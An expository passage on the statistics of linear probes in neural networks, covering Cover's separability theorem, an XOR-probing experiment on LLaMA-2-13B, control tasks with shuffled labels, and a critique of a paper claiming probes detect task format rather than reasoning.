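The final layer of a typical neural network classifier is a linear classifier whose measurements are the activations of the layer before it, the numbers that layer computes for each input. For any fixed setting of the earlier layers, Cover's count is correct with d as the number of these activations. The probability he derived from the count does not apply to a trained network, because he assumed that the labels were drawn at random after the measurements were fixed, whereas training adjusts the measurements to fit the labels.

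If a network's last layer has a single activation, a threshold on that activation can realise only 200 of the dichotomies of 100 training images. But training can make the desired labelling one of those 200 by giving high values to one class and low values to the other. The number of labellings the whole network can fit depends on all its weights, not just on the width of its last layer.

Training can make classes linearly separable even when their labels are random. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) cites a 2017 finding by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues that neural networks can fit random noise. Suppose a network with 512 final activations fits coin-toss labels for 50,000 images. If the activations had been fixed before the labels were drawn, the chance that the classes would be linearly separable would have been below one in 10^13,000.

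Cover's probability applies again once training is over, because the activations of a frozen network cannot adapt to labels later assigned to new inputs by coin toss.

### Reading XOR from a language model

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on the activations of a frozen network. Researchers use probes to test whether the activations encode a property of the input, such as whether a sentence is true.

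In 2024 the interpretability researcher Sam Marks used probes to test a claim he thought was absurd. Another researcher had suggested that if probes can read two features from a language model's activations, they can often read the XOR of those features too, even when the model has no obvious use for it. Marks took 1,500 statements such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada" and 1,500 negated ones. He put "Alice:" in front of half of each kind and "Bob:" in front of the rest. The XOR of "Alice" and "not" is true if a statement contains exactly one of the two words, a property with no natural meaning.

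Marks ran the statements through the model LLaMA-2-13B and recorded the 5,120 activations in layer 14 at each statement's final full stop. He trained probes on 80% of the statements, which is 2,400 points in 5,120 dimensions. If these points are in general position, a hyperplane can realise any labelling of them, so perfect training accuracy gives no information about the model. Only accuracy on the remaining 600 statements is informative. Guessing would give 50% there, with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points.

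A better baseline for XOR is 75%, because a probe that can use only the two original features has to classify the four corners of the square, and a hyperplane can get three of them right. In every case Marks tried, the probes for XOR were perfect or nearly perfect on the held-out statements. The separation was therefore systematic, and the activations had to contain something beyond the two features, much like the product x₁x₂ that makes the corners of the square separable. When Marks subtracted the average activation of the negated statements from each of them, and did the same for the unnegated statements, a probe could no longer detect "not" but could still detect the XOR.

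Marks shuffled the weights within each parameter of a copy of the model and repeated the test. Probes could still detect "Alice" and "not", but the XOR probe's accuracy did not exceed 75%. High dimension and an arbitrary nonlinear map were evidently not enough to make XOR linearly readable in this case. One commenter objected that the control is weak because a scrambled network lacks the general-purpose representations that might make XOR readable. Another researcher passed artificial features through small random networks and could recover their XOR only if the input contained many copies of each feature.

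Some of the probes on the shuffled model scored well below 50%, which should not happen with independent test data. The train-test split probably caused this. Suppose ten statements mention India, five true and five false, and the training set contains all five true ones and three false ones. A probe may learn to associate "India" with "true", but both test statements about India are false. This dependence between the training and test sets lowers accuracy, so it cannot explain the success with XOR. Memorised cities cannot explain it either, because a statement and its negation share a city and a speaker but have opposite XOR labels.

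To check the small-sample problem, Marks also ran the probes on 10,000 inputs made of random text and arbitrary final words. The same split gives 8,000 training points, which is still far enough below the separating capacity of 10,242 that random labels are practically always separable.

Attempts to replicate the finding had mixed results. One researcher tested another model on Amazon reviews and could read the speaker and the sentiment with over 90% accuracy, but could read their XOR with at most 75% accuracy, no better than the baseline. In the small model Pythia-70m, others found XOR accuracy above 75% only in the last layer and at one stage of training. XOR features are clearly readable in some models, but it is doubtful that this holds across models and features in general.

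Forster's theorem on sign rank implies that if n features can occur in all 2^n combinations, linear probes need at least 2^(n/2) dimensions to read the XOR of every subset of them. Affine probes on 5,120 activations can therefore read all these XORs for at most 24 features. The theorem does not rule out reading the XORs of pairs among many more features.

### Why readable XORs could mislead a probe

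Marks argued that if XORs are readable, probes should often fail on new kinds of data. Suppose we train a probe for truth on statements without negations. "True XOR negated" is then a spurious feature that matches the truth label on every training statement but has the opposite value on every negated statement. Checking the training data for correlations between truth and negation would not reveal this, because negation never varies there.

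As with animals and backgrounds, each feature contributes to the largest-margin probe's score in proportion to the square of its strength. On negated statements, the XOR's contribution counts against the correct label. If the two features are equally strong, the case Marks started from, their contributions cancel on these statements and the probe does no better than chance. If truth is twice as strong as the XOR, the score is 5 units on statements without negation and 3 on negated ones, still with the correct sign.

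Probes often generalise, as Marks acknowledged. In his data, a truth probe trained on Alice's statements worked on Bob's, although transfer from unnegated to negated statements was worse. The most likely reason that probes generalise is that XORs are weaker than the original features. Marks ordered the directions by how much the activations vary along them. He found negation in the first direction and the speaker in the third, but their XOR became visible only from about the sixth.

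Neuroscientists have a standard test for this kind of transfer. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* describes training a decoder to tell triangles from circles using only red shapes, then testing it on blue ones. If shape and colour lie along perpendicular directions and nothing else varies, the decoder works on the blue shapes without retraining.

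Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, offers an explanation for why XORs can be readable and yet do limited damage. He trained a small network to compute the AND of every pair among 100 inputs, only three of which were active at a time. There are 4,950 pairs, and in the standard version the network had 1,000 neurons, so each neuron had to serve many pairs. The weights settled near two values, typically about 0.1 and −0.25. For any two inputs, this gives four classes of neurons. With an offset of 0.05, and ignoring noise from other inputs, their outputs are:

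| First input | Second input | Both weights 0.1 | Only first weight 0.1 | Only second weight 0.1 | Both weights −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The four columns are linearly independent, so weighted sums of them can produce any function of the two inputs. The network learned to compute AND, and XOR became readable as a by-product. But reading XOR requires class weights with a total length of 16.3, compared with 6.8 for reading one input. Newgas concludes that a probe with a penalty on its weights will usually learn to read a single input rather than XOR.

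The table also provides enough data to calculate how a largest-margin probe for the first input would behave if it used the four class outputs as coordinates and were trained only on cases where the second input is 0. Its weights would be 4, 4, −2 and −2, and its threshold would be 0.7, midway between its training scores of 0.2 and 1.2. When the second input is 1, the scores would be 0.3 and 1.0, which are closer together but still on the correct sides of the threshold.

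### Random labels as a control

Retraining the probe on shuffled labels tests for chance separation. If the probe still fits the training data perfectly, its perfect fit to the real labels is no evidence that the activations carry the property. For Marks's 2,400 statements, Cover's theorem predicts a perfect fit to the shuffled labels.

Hewitt and Liang popularized a related idea, control tasks, in 2019. They trained probes to read parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random and used that tag wherever the word occurred. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

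| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

These accuracies, measured on held-out sentences, can be far above chance because the same words recur there with the same random tags. The control therefore measures how well a probe can recognise words and memorise a tag for each. If each example were labelled by its own coin toss instead, a probe could not be expected to beat chance on held-out sentences. Accuracy was slightly higher in ELMo's first layer than in its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher in the second. The first layer's higher accuracy may come from word identity being easier to read there.

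Control accuracy depends on the model as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that this accuracy drops substantially when the activations come from a model with random weights. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that linear probes are still more selective than nonlinear ones in more recent language models.

Many current studies shuffle the labels of individual examples and report accuracy on held-out data. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), three-class probes on 13 models had accuracies of 0.69 to 0.91 with real labels and an average of 0.332 with shuffled ones. But as with the simulated spectra, held-out accuracy would be at chance even if the probe separated the shuffled training set perfectly. This version of the control mainly detects mistakes in the procedure, such as test examples that end up in the training set.

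Shuffling the labels can also show the effect of picking the best of many results. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model's medical answers were correct. Each probe's score was the probability that it ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one, which is 0.5 for guessing. With shuffled labels, the score averaged 0.488 over all layers, but the best layer reached 0.622 in one case. Probes trained on the real labels scored 0.71 to 0.77, which is still higher, but by less than a comparison with 0.5 suggests.

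The same paper concludes that its probe detects correctness rather than spurious structure. Shuffling the labels cannot establish this, because it breaks their link to every feature, spurious or not. *Excess Separability* (2026), which compares two sets of test items, therefore calls for a second control alongside random labels, the strongest classifier one can build from surface differences between the sets.

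### Reasoning or format?

In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) show that held-out accuracy can reveal little about a spurious feature. They ran the language model Qwen3-14B on 750 tasks, using 250 from each of three benchmarks to represent a type of reasoning: LogiQA 2.0 for deductive, ARC-Challenge for inductive, and αNLI for abductive reasoning, the search for the best explanation. They then trained linear probes to identify the type of reasoning from the 5,120 activations at the last token of each task.

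The probes were 100% accurate in five-fold cross-validation at layer 32 of 40. With 600 training tasks in 5,120 dimensions, a perfect fit to the training data was to be expected, but perfect accuracy on held-out tasks rules out chance separation. Sahoo and colleagues found no comparable result in 5,000 runs with permuted labels.

But each type of reasoning came from a single benchmark, so a probe for the benchmark had the same labels and was necessarily 100% accurate too. The benchmarks differ in vocabulary, subject and layout. The αNLI tasks offer two answers and the others four, so the number of options alone is enough to get two thirds of the labels right. The paper's figure of 33.3% must be a mistake. Without αNLI, the probe still separated the other two benchmarks almost perfectly.

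Sahoo and colleagues then used regression to remove the part of the activations that could be predicted from the benchmark, the number of options and the length of the response. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, against 33.3% for guessing, and they concluded that format explains the whole separation. This conclusion doesn't follow, because the benchmark and the type of reasoning are the same variable here, so removing one removes the other. Accuracy would have fallen in the same way if the activations had encoded only the type of reasoning. They acknowledge that this step may delete genuine signal, and leave a regression without the benchmark variable to future work.

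Two further experiments do not settle the question. In the first, the researchers compared the model's written reasoning with a description of each type. The closest description was the intended one for 42.5% of the 750 texts, compared with 33.3% expected by chance. They take this as a sign that the model reasons in much the same way throughout, but the result is about five standard deviations above chance. In the second, they pushed the activations from one type towards another while the model worked on tasks it had previously got wrong. It then solved 40.0% of them, compared with 31.7% for pushes in random directions. Five of the 20 random directions did at least as well as the targeted one, but with no more than 15 tasks, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

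The data therefore cannot fully support the claim in the paper's title. The probes may have detected format, reasoning or both, and more tasks from the same three benchmarks would not show which. A better test would use several benchmarks for each type of reasoning and keep some of them out of training. This test is impossible with one benchmark per type, because leaving out a benchmark removes the only examples of its type. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) takes a similar precaution by leaving entire types of scenario out of the training data, in addition to shuffling labels.
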